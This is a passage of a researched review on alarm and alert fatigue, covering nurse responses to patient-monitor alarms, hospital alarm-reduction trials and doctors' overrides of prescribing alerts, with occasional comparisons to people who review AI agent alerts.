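Bonafide and colleagues then filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours on a medical unit of the same hospital. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or one in 235, were actionable. This time the researchers had enough data to consider many influences on response time at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that several factors affected response time, but the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not.

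| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm had needed it | 10.7 |
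| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Response times also grew by about 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. At that rate, a nurse who took five minutes to answer an alarm at the start of the shift would take about 15 minutes eight hours later.

The second study deserves more weight on the effect of recent alarms because it has more than twice as many hours of video and adjusts for factors that the first could not. However, it covered only a general unit, and the first study found the larger proportional slowdown in intensive care. A count of alarms over two hours also doesn't measure how years of such alarms affect a nurse.

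### Desensitized or well informed

Bonafide and colleagues propose that nurses quickly and intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life, and hurry if a threat seems likely. This differs from the standard explanation for slow responses, desensitization, in which nurses stop reacting to alarms in general.

Most of the differences in the table are better explained by nurses inferring which alarms needed a quick response. Nurses responded faster to alarms for lethal rhythms and for children who had already needed help. They may have taken longer when a parent was in the room because the parent could call them if something was wrong. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under one minute on average, although they were usually far slower. Nurses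 who had stopped distinguishing between alarms should have been slow to answer these too.

That one-minute average rests on at most 50 alarms, and an average can hide one or two disastrous delays. The link between fast responses and actionable alarms may also be partly circular. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if it led to an intervention or a bedside consultation, or if it should have done so but staff missed or misread it. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find a child who needs suction. If the nurse takes ten minutes, the child may have recovered by then, and a reviewer watching the film may decide that the alarm needed no action. If the 2017 study used the same definition, then besides nurses responding faster to actionable alarms, some alarms would have been classed as actionable because nurses responded fast.

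The effect of the time of day is harder to explain as nurses inferring that an alarm is false, because an alarm at the end of a shift is presumably as likely to be real as one at the start. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, though unfinished work may also pile up during a shift. The effect of experience could come from nurses growing numb to alarms over the years, or from learning which ones they can ignore. New nurses may rush to every alarm because they can't yet tell which ones matter.

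Nurses also had little choice but to be selective. The monitors in the 2017 study produced about 21 alarms an hour for each filmed patient. If a nurse spent two minutes on each, one child's alarms would take up about 43 minutes of every hour.

The right remedy depends on whether nurses are desensitized to alarms or are judging how likely each one is to matter. Suppose a hospital silenced half of its alarms at random. Desensitized nurses should become more responsive, because they would hear fewer alarms. Nurses who judge the odds would have no reason to change, because each remaining alarm would be as likely as before to be pointless. To get them to respond faster, the hospital would have to remove mainly the pointless alarms or tell nurses more about each one. In the 2015 study, the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

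A nurse who correctly believes that 99% of a child's alarms are harmless will still respond late to some of the other 1%. Likewise, a reviewer would have good reason to trust an agent whose last hundred alerts were harmless, but could be slow to stop it if the next alert is serious.

### A test with premature babies

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied a Dutch unit where each premature baby had a private room. Critical alarms went to handheld devices that the nurses carried. For each of ten babies, a camera took a picture of the door every five seconds, for a total of 2,369 hours. There were 5,451 critical alarms in that time. When an alarm went off with no nurse in the room, one entered within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

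Responses depended on what the alarm was and how long it lasted. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were about one and a half times as high for a slow heart rate and about a third as high for a ventilator problem. The odds rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, and nurses who came took a median of 55 seconds to arrive, so most alarms stopped before anyone could reach the room.

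Nurses were also more likely to come to babies with acute problems, such as a blood infection or a brain hemorrhage, and less likely to come to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips and recovers.

The results for individual babies allow a rough test of desensitization. If frequent alarms desensitize nurses, they should respond to a smaller share of alarms from babies with higher alarm rates. For the baby with the fewest alarms, 75 in 126 hours, nurses responded within 90 seconds to only about 10% of the alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room. A baby with a blood infection had 517 alarms in 327 hours, a rate more than twice as high, and nurses responded to about 48% of that baby's alarms under the same conditions. Across all ten babies, the alarm rate had almost no relation to the share of alarms that nurses answered.

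This supports inference, but ten babies are too few to be conclusive. After Joshi and colleagues adjusted for the type and duration of each alarm, the baby with the most alarms was the least likely to get a response. That baby also had chronic lung disease, so either numbness or good judgment could explain the result. The baby with the second-most alarms was more likely than average to get a response. The researchers did not include earlier alarms in their model, so they could not directly test whether a run of alarms slowed the nurses down.

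A nurse who doesn't go to the bedside may still have noticed the alarm. In a questionnaire, 56 nurses from the unit said that they look at their handheld device at once and use other information, such as the baby's history, to decide whether to go. They could also check the baby's heart and oxygen traces on a screen elsewhere. If they then decided not to go, the camera would record no response. Similarly, a log that records only clicks could make an agent reviewer look negligent for reading an alert and correctly leaving it alone.

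The Dutch and American results conflict on one point. Many of the Dutch nurses said they respond faster when parents are in the room, but the Philadelphia nurses responded more slowly. Perhaps parents of very premature babies worry more, or perhaps what nurses say differs from what they do. A cue that nurses in one hospital take to mean an alarm can wait may not mean the same in another.

Waiting also has risks. Joshi and colleagues cite research that linked spells of low oxygen lasting more than a minute to death and disability among extremely premature babies. A nurse who waits to see whether a dip corrects itself has less time to help if it doesn't.

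Johansson and colleagues' larger study of Swedish emergency departments measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than one second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Staff under pressure seem to have prioritized the most severe alarms and let the rest wait. However, the researchers could not tell which alarms were true, so they can't say whether staff were right to rely on the severity labels.

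Their interviews with 20 staff suggest another reason alarms go unanswered. Nearly everyone thought the whole team was responsible for alarms, but one physician said that when the nurse is away, the others may not react because each thinks the alarm is somebody else's problem. This involves neither numbness nor good judgment, and it could happen in any alert queue that several reviewers share.

### Deaths after missed alarms

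Much of the concern about alarm fatigue comes from reports of deaths. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration have attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. In 2013 the commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the serious alarm-related incidents it knew of.

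These reports can show how a failure happens. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a patient with a weak heart signal whose monitor kept falsely reporting a stopped heart, the same fault that produced 5,725 alarms for one patient in San Francisco. A nurse and a doctor silenced all the patient's heart alarms, and nobody checked on the patient for about four hours. The nurse then found the patient dead, probably from a dangerous heart rhythm, though the cause was never clear. Average response times would not have revealed this failure, because no heart alarms sounded after the staff silenced them.

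The term "alarm-related" covers quite different events. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) mentions a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on. Either alarm fatigue or forgetfulness could explain that mistake. Federal investigators inferred alarm fatigue in the 2010 death because no nurse remembered hearing the alarms, but nurses might also forget alarms that they heard and judged unimportant.

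Researchers can't calculate a death rate from such reports. A death is counted only if someone connects it to an alarm and reports it, so a hospital that investigates carefully may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't. If reports doubled after a national campaign, nurses might be ignoring twice as many alarms, or hospitals might have started looking for alarm-related deaths. Researchers would also need to know how many important alarms sounded in all the hospitals that could have reported a death, including alarms that staff answered late without harm.

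When a patient dies after an unanswered alarm, it is also hard to know whether a faster response would have saved them. In San Francisco, three of the six patients with sustained ventricular tachycardia had asked not to be resuscitated, or had such an order in place, and all three died. Staff made full attempts to revive the other three, and two still died.

### Asking nurses about alarm fatigue

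*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) used a nine-item German questionnaire at a Munich hospital. The 59 nurses who answered every item averaged 17.7 on a scale from 0 to 36, which the researchers describe as moderate to high fatigue. They note that there is no gold standard for measuring alarm fatigue, so nobody knows what score corresponds to slow or missed responses to alarms.

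Some items cover headaches, concentration and motivation, while others cover whether the ward regularly updates its instructions on alarms and whether staff adjust the limits to each patient. A nurse on a badly run ward could therefore get a high score without being tired of alarms. Scores correlated only moderately, at 0.52, with the nurses' own ratings of their alarm fatigue.

The survey found no significant difference between experienced and new nurses, but only six of the nurses with complete scores had a year's experience or less, so it could have detected only a very large difference. The result therefore doesn't contradict the faster responses of new nurses in Philadelphia.

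Bråberg and colleagues reviewed 13 mostly quantitative studies and cite one finding that 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. Such answers are good evidence that nurses find alarms a burden, which is reason enough to reduce them. But the answers can't show how many alarms nurses ignored or whether those alarms mattered.

The Dutch study measured both how nurses felt about alarms and how they responded to them, and the two differed considerably. The nurses did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, and most considered critical alarms clinically relevant. Yet for about three-quarters of the critical alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room, no nurse entered within 90 seconds. The questionnaire alone would have given the hospital little reason to expect this.

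## Trials of fewer and better-sorted hospital alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarm fatigue by changing what sets off an alarm and who hears it. Two changes that remove the same number of alarms can hide different problems from nurses. Nearly all of these hospital projects counted alarms, but only a few timed nurses' responses, and fewer still checked whether harm to patients fell.

### Wider limits and short delays

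When a hospital widens a default limit, a reading has to be further from normal before the alarm sounds. This removes alarms for readings just past the old limit, including some early warnings about patients who are slowly getting worse.

Paine and colleagues describe a 1997 randomized trial in a recovery room that tested a wider alarm limit by itself. Lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients in that group had significantly more genuine episodes of low oxygen. Nurses who heard an alarm at 90% had probably roused patients or given them oxygen before the level fell further, so some of the alarms the new limit removed had been useful.

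The researchers also calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit. A lower limit gives no alarm for long, shallow dips, but with the delay nurses would have learned later about sudden, severe drops.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effects of both changes from four weeks of alarms in Helsinki operating rooms. The table gives the largest reduction each change could have produced.

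| Alarm | New limit | New limit alone | Extra 10-second delay alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 88%, was 90% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure | 75 mmHg, was 80 | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart | 35 beats a minute, was 40 | 82% | 55% | 97% |

The paper's discussion gives 8% for the new slow-heart limit, but this looks like a misprint. In its data, 82% of those alarms had values above 35, and 8% wouldn't fit the combined figure. A delay does little to reduce blood pressure alarms because the cuff takes a single measurement, which stands until the next one.

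The real reductions would be smaller, because some readings that set off an alarm at 89% would have kept falling past 88%. Doctors also might not want all these changes. Anesthesiologists in a survey cited by Jämsä and colleagues chose limits that averaged 88% for oxygen, 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats a minute for heart rate. For blood pressure and heart rate, they wanted earlier alarms than the existing defaults.

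The argument for delaying alarms is that most of them are short. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) report 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, and the median audible alarm lasted eight seconds. The researchers suggest a 10-second delay, but the settings they list already included a 15-second delay, so it is hard to predict how much another change would help.

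They also didn't record which alarms needed a response, and a short alarm can matter. The babies were receiving drugs for pauses in their breathing, so a run of brief oxygen dips could mean the drugs weren't working. A monitor with a longer delay would need another way to report such a run.

### Limits fitted to the patient

Many of the Kenyan alarms came from an upper limit on blood oxygen that may not have suited the baby. The monitors sounded when blood oxygen rose above 96% or fell below 85%, and high readings caused 57% of the oxygen alarms. The upper limit is meant for babies on extra oxygen, who can receive too much. Under the study protocol, staff were supposed to switch it off for other babies, but they didn't do so consistently. Switching it off for a baby breathing ordinary air removes alarms without hiding anything staff need to know.

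A limit fitted to a patient today may be too loose tomorrow, and a nurse tired of an alarm may choose a limit that silences it. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies of alarms, mostly from intensive care. In one, on a children's unit, adjusting heart and breathing limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff fitted the limits. The increase isn't necessarily a failure, since some patients need tighter limits than the default.

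Nurses seldom adjust alarm limits for individual patients. Only 1.9% of the Helsinki alarms about a patient's condition came from a limit that someone had changed. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, gave intensive care nurses in Iran a manual and a six-session workshop. Afterwards, 86% of alarms still came from monitors without personalized settings.

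One reason may be that the monitors are hard to use. In the simulation described in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, half of 30 intensive care nurses failed to change the lower limit for average blood pressure to 65 on a type of monitor their own units used, though most managed to change another blood pressure limit. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and standard training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit, where nurses also complained that the monitors were complicated.

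### Duplicate alarms and loose sensors

Monitors can report one event twice. Those in Helsinki, for instance, had separate alarms for a low heart rate and for "bradycardia", the medical term for a slow heart rate, both set at 40 beats a minute. Removing one alarm loses nothing if both use the same sensor. If they use different sensors, the second alarm can still sound when the first sensor fails, so a hospital should check which sensor each alarm uses before removing either.

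Better contact between the sensor and the skin can reduce false alarms without hiding real problems. In signal detection theory, this means raising the monitor's sensitivity without changing its threshold. Changing an electrode takes nurses some time, and the monitor receives no signal while they do it.

Yousefinya and colleagues cite a project in which nurses replaced heart electrodes daily on two units. Alarms per bed fell by 47% on one unit and 44% on the other, but the number of critical alarms didn't change. In San Francisco, many false alarms for dangerous rhythms came from pacemakers and from algorithms that ignored good signals, and replacing electrodes wouldn't fix either problem. The benefit probably depends on how many alarms come from loose sensors. In Helsinki, 72% of alarms were about the equipment, and most of those were for a detached lead or oxygen probe.

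### A named nurse and a backup

Sending an alarm to a particular nurse's pager makes one person responsible for it. This addresses the problem in the Swedish emergency departments, where staff could each assume that an alarm was somebody else's job. But that nurse may be busy with another patient, so the alarm needs a backup recipient.

The AAMI Foundation's *Using Data to Drive Alarm System Improvement Efforts*, a 2012 account of work at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, describes units where the pager system passed alarms on to a backup. The team rated devices by priority and by risk. A machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs had very high priority but very low risk, because a caregiver is always in the room with it. A ventilator rated high on both, so its alarms needed a backup. The risk rating therefore depended on whether anyone would notice the problem without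 the alarm.

The hospital also has to choose how long an alarm waits before it goes to the backup. If the wait is too short, the backup gets alarms that the first nurse is already dealing with, and if it is too long, the patient waits longer for help. There is little evidence on the best time. Paine and colleagues found one project built mainly around pagers, and its report included neither a statistical test nor safety results.

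A hospital can also pay people to watch the monitors around the clock and call the nurse when something is wrong. The Johns Hopkins committee recommended this, but the hospital judged it too expensive and found no good evidence that it worked better than cheaper methods, and only two units used it. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives* makes a much stronger claim for central monitoring, but it is the hospital's own account of its service.

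### Johns Hopkins and Boston

Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor alarm fatigue*, reported the first of the Johns Hopkins projects, on a unit for patients who need less than intensive care. They adjusted the default limits, trained nurses to fit limits to each patient and changed the software to make critical alarms easier to hear. They also removed duplicate alarms, according to MDedge's *Three tips decreasing alarm fatigue*. Critical alarms fell by 43%. One had sounded every 92 seconds at the start, so the reduction would leave one about every 160 seconds. Because the project combined several changes, we can't tell how much each contributed.

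The hospital then reviewed about 300 settings with the nurse and physician leaders of each monitored unit. For each alarm, the team asked, "When this alarm goes off, what do you do?" If the answer was nothing, the team usually replaced the sound with a message on the screen. Units could refuse a change, and a few did. On six units, alarms per bed fell by 24% to 74%.

The question quickly tests whether an alarm is actionable, and a company could ask its reviewers the same thing about each type of alert. But it measures what staff do now, which may not be what they should do. If nurses have learned to ignore an alarm that matters, the results will favor silencing it.

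Boston Medical Center changed the alarm tiers themselves on its cardiac unit. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) explains that only alarms in the middle tier, called "warning", had preceded some life-threatening heart rhythms. The hospital raised warning alarms to "crisis" alarms, which require immediate action, and nurses set alarm limits to suit each patient. It also removed many lower-level alarms that needed no immediate response. As a result, nurses heard fewer alarms and had to act on those that remained.

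Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reported that alarms on the 24-bed unit fell from 88,000 a week to 10,000 (89%). When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, alarms fell from a million a week to 400,000 (60%). The smaller reduction suggests that a pilot unit's results may not carry over fully to the rest of a hospital. Paine and colleagues note that the published study of the pilot, by Whalen and colleagues, found no increase in adverse events.

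### Priorities and regulation

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, sorts alarms into high, medium and low priority by how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responded, and how soon. High priority calls for an immediate response, medium for a prompt one and low for awareness. For example, a threat of death within minutes is high priority, and a reversible injury that would develop slowly is low.

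An alarm's priority, like the urgency levels in Bliss's experiment, doesn't show how likely the alarm is to be true. A monitor that misreads a weak signal as a stopped heart still raises a high-priority alarm.

If a hospital marks too many alarms as high priority, the label stops helping nurses choose which to answer first. On the Helsinki monitors, when several alarms occurred at once, only the highest-priority one sounded. This works well if one alarm in twenty is high priority, but if half are, a nurse will often face several high-priority alarms together, and the standard offers no way to rank them. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed the most severe alarms within seconds even at busy times, but they might not have managed this if most alarms had been in that category. The Boston hospital could raise the priority of its warning alarms because it had removed so many others.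 No trial has varied the share of high-priority alarms on a ward to find out at what share the label stops helping nurses.

In 2013 the Joint Commission set a national goal requiring American hospitals to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. Hospitals had until 2016 to develop policies for managing those alarms. The goal does not limit the number of alarms or set a maximum response time. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues described alarm safety as an ongoing priority for the commission.

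### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Most alarm projects compare one unit before and after a change. A trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia shows how misleading this comparison can be. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned four units to discuss the patients with the most alarms at a daily staff meeting and four to carry on as usual. At the meeting, staff reviewed the alarms of up to four patients and agreed on changes.

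Among patients whom staff discussed at a meeting, the alarm rate was 135 a day lower in the 24 hours after the meeting than in the 24 hours before. The rate also fell by 38 a day among patients who had a similar number of alarms but were not discussed. The researchers had selected patients during a few hours when their alarms were unusually frequent, and such patients tend to have fewer alarms afterward anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Subtracting the comparison patients' drop leaves a reduction of 97 alarms a day, rather than 135, to attribute to the meetings.

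Even the figure of 97 needs careful interpretation, because much of the reduction may have come from monitoring patients less. Staff chose to stop monitoring the patient in 32% of the discussions that led to a change, and to monitor only during sleep or when the patient was unsupervised in another 24%. They widened heart-rate limits in 13% and lengthened the delay before an oxygen alarm in 5%. Monitoring patients less is reasonable if they didn't need it, but it provides little evidence about the effect of better limits.

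Across whole units, the meetings had no detectable effect. Alarms rose by 6 per patient per day on the four units with meetings and by 8 on the others. Without the comparison units, the meetings would have seemed to make things worse. Staff discussed less than one patient per unit per day, out of about 17. If each discussion removed 97 alarms for one day, the unit's average would fall by about five alarms per patient per day, which was within the trial's margin of error.

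In the Iranian project, observers spent 100 hours on the unit before the workshop and 100 hours after it. False alarms fell by 54%, but true alarms almost doubled, from 142 to 267. The workshop would not have made patients sicker, so the patients or the observers' judgments had probably changed. That change could also explain part of the fall in false alarms.

Hospitals were also responding to the Joint Commission's goal during these years, so several changes could affect a unit at once. The Philadelphia researchers accounted for this when they paired units before assigning them, which a project with no comparison unit can't do. Journals may also be more likely to publish successful projects than failed ones. This might help explain why individual projects report large reductions, while a 2023 meta-analysis cited by Ferreira and colleagues found only a small overall effect on the number of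 alarms.

### Whether nurses respond more

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* used a simulator to test whether fewer alarms lead to better responses. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins while handling alarms and other tasks. Half faced 18 alarms at the default settings, and the other half faced 11 because the experimenters had removed seven that needed no action. Both groups had the same eight actionable alarms.

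The group with fewer alarms answered 87% of them and handled 3% of those incorrectly, compared with 69% and 10% in the default group. But the default group answered more alarms in total, about 12.4 per person against 9.5. The study doesn't report responses to the actionable alarms separately. Based on these averages, participants in the default group could have answered anywhere from 30% to 100% of the actionable alarms, and those in the other group from 82% to 100%. The lower load may have helped a lot, or both groups may have answered every actionable alarm and skipped only some of the others.

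The share of alarms that got an effective response from the Iranian nurses also rose, from 39% to 47%, because there were fewer alarms. The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245. A company that measures its reviewers by the percentage of alerts they handle could see a similar improvement without stopping any more harm. It would need to measure responses to real problems separately.

In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) timed nurses' responses to alarms in intensive care units in Istanbul. On one unit, a card under each monitor reminded nurses to check the sensors and alarm limits. After 15 days, their average response time had fallen from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium and from 13 to 10 for high. Response times on three comparison units showed almost no change.

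That is better evidence than a study of one unit, but the researchers didn't assign the units at random, and each measurement covered only 24 hours. The comparison units had no high-priority alarms in that time. Several of their results were identical to two decimal places before and after, which would be surprising if the researchers had measured them again. Repeated alarms fell by only 8% to 10%, so the card may have helped by making nurses more attentive to alarms.

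### Whether fewer patients come to harm

There is even less evidence about the effects on patients. Ferreira and colleagues found no large randomized trial across several hospitals, and the studies they reviewed rarely measured patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026) also found limited direct evidence that managing alarms improves safety.

Some projects did look for harm. In the Philadelphia trial, no patient whom staff had discussed had a cardiac arrest call, and the 26 emergency team calls for these patients were all unrelated to the changes. Paine and colleagues cite a children's ward project that reported no missed emergencies. These results are reassuring, but a small project can easily have no disasters even if it has made one more likely. The recovery-room trial, which randomized patients, found more episodes of low oxygen with the wider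 limit.

The most encouraging result comes from a 2010 project on an adult ward, also covered in Paine and colleagues' review. The hospital began monitoring every patient, with wide limits and delays that kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care fell. But the patients had not been continuously monitored before, so the project can't show that fewer alarms are safer than more. It does suggest that monitoring can help patients while raising very few alarms.

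Deaths and cardiac arrests are too rare for most projects to detect a benefit. The San Francisco units, for example, had 77 beds and 17 arrests a month. If a change prevented one arrest in five, the units would have to run for about 21 months with the old alarms and 21 with the new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a trial comparing monitoring with and without alerts, with a recruitment target of only 200 patients in London.

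Falls are common enough to study, and many hospitals try to prevent them with a pressure pad on the bed or chair that sounds an alarm when an at-risk patient gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to cut back on these alarms or stop using them. The wards changed over in pairs at the start of randomly chosen months.

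Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to be worth their cost and disturbance. They chose two per 1,000 days of occupied beds, or about one fall every 25 days on a full 20-bed ward. Cutting back on alarms led to an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper confidence limit just under two, so it narrowly met the committee's standard. Stopping completely led to an estimated 0.90 more falls, with an upper limit of 3.68, so its safety remained uncertain.

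Wards often missed their targets. Those told to cut back were in the intended range in only 22 of 45 monthly checks, so the groups were more alike and a difference between them was harder to find. Staff on these wards also more often placed patients where people could see them from outside the room. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions against treating a drop in alarms as a success if it shifts the work to manual watching. In Melbourne, that extra watching may partly explain why falls didn't clearly increase.

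## Alerts read on a screen in prescribing and computer security

A nurse usually has to go and look at the patient after a bedside alarm. A warning about a prescription or a suspicious network connection is more like an agent alert, because a professional reads a description of the case and decides what to do. A prescribing warning interrupts a doctor who is placing an order, much as an approval prompt interrupts a programmer. Security alerts mostly arrive in a queue, and judging them is a main part of an analyst's job.

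### What an override means

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations and put the overall override rate at 80%.

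Many of these overrides are sensible. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the allergy in the record may be wrong. Doctors also often override a warning and then do what it recommends, such as ordering a blood test to watch for side effects. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons they give, though selecting that reason doesn't show whether they went on to do it.

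Some researchers have therefore asked pharmacists or doctors to judge the overrides afterwards. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. The table shows four kinds of alert from one of these, a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides not judged appropriate, which assumes that the judged overrides were typical.

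| Alert about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were right and most of the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

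These judgments are hard to compare between studies. Raters within a study usually agreed closely, but each research team wrote its own criteria, and the share of overrides of drug interaction alerts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% between studies. Some of that range must come from the criteria, so a figure of 12% in one hospital and 62% in another doesn't show that the first hospital's doctors are more careless.

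Few overrides lead to harm that the alert could have prevented. Van der Sijs cites three studies in which 2% to 6% of overridden alerts preceded an adverse event. In two of them, researchers also judged whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. If the 0.8% rate held for a doctor who overrides 1,000 alerts a year, eight of that doctor's patients would still be avoidably harmed each year. Some overrides are also careless. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

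In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure of alert fatigue than the override rate. Only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined had a working definition of the term. They suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also argue that if fatigue were the main problem, doctors would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. In the table the rates run from 29% to 78%, so the doctors were distinguishing between types of alert. They seem to have misjudged the interaction and kidney alerts, and clearer explanations might help with that more than fewer alerts would.

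### Workload or repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One is that clinicians are overloaded, with too much to do and too many useless alerts to sort through. The other is that they become desensitized to an alert they have seen many times. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

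The table compares how often clinicians accepted reminders, after splitting them at the median on each measure.

| Measure | Acceptance among clinicians above the median | Acceptance among clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

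Acceptance was lower when more reminders were repeats, but it was not associated with workload. After adjustment for the other factors, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The finding on workload is weaker than it looks because the study measured workload in patients per year, which mostly reflects how many hours a clinician works at the clinics. A part-time doctor with a packed morning counts as having a low workload, so the study can't show whether clinicians dismiss more alerts when they are rushed.

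To look for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccine reminder showed this pattern, possibly because many patients would have been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season. However, six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so any desensitization may have happened before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

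Records of repeated alerts suggest a simpler reason for many overrides: the clinician had already decided. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats 88% of the time, while those who accepted it the first time dismissed repeats 52% of the time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who has concluded that a patient tolerates two drugs has no reason to reconsider at every refill. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* similarly found that each additional alert about a painkiller made an override more likely. Doctors accepted alerts more often when more than about 13 months had passed since the last prescription, and the researchers suggest letting doctors "snooze" the alert for a year.

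Silencing repeats would remove more useful alerts of some types than of others. Clinicians accepted about one in eight repeats of a reminder they had first dismissed, perhaps because the first one came at a bad moment, but only one in a thousand such repeats of a drug alert. A company could use its own logs to calculate how often reviewers accept repeats of an alert before it stops showing them the ones they have already dismissed.

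When an alert appears also matters. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and being asked to update something unrelated. The reminders in Ancker's study usually appeared when the clinician opened the chart, so clinicians may have overridden some of them because they came at a bad time.

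### Severity tiers and hard stops

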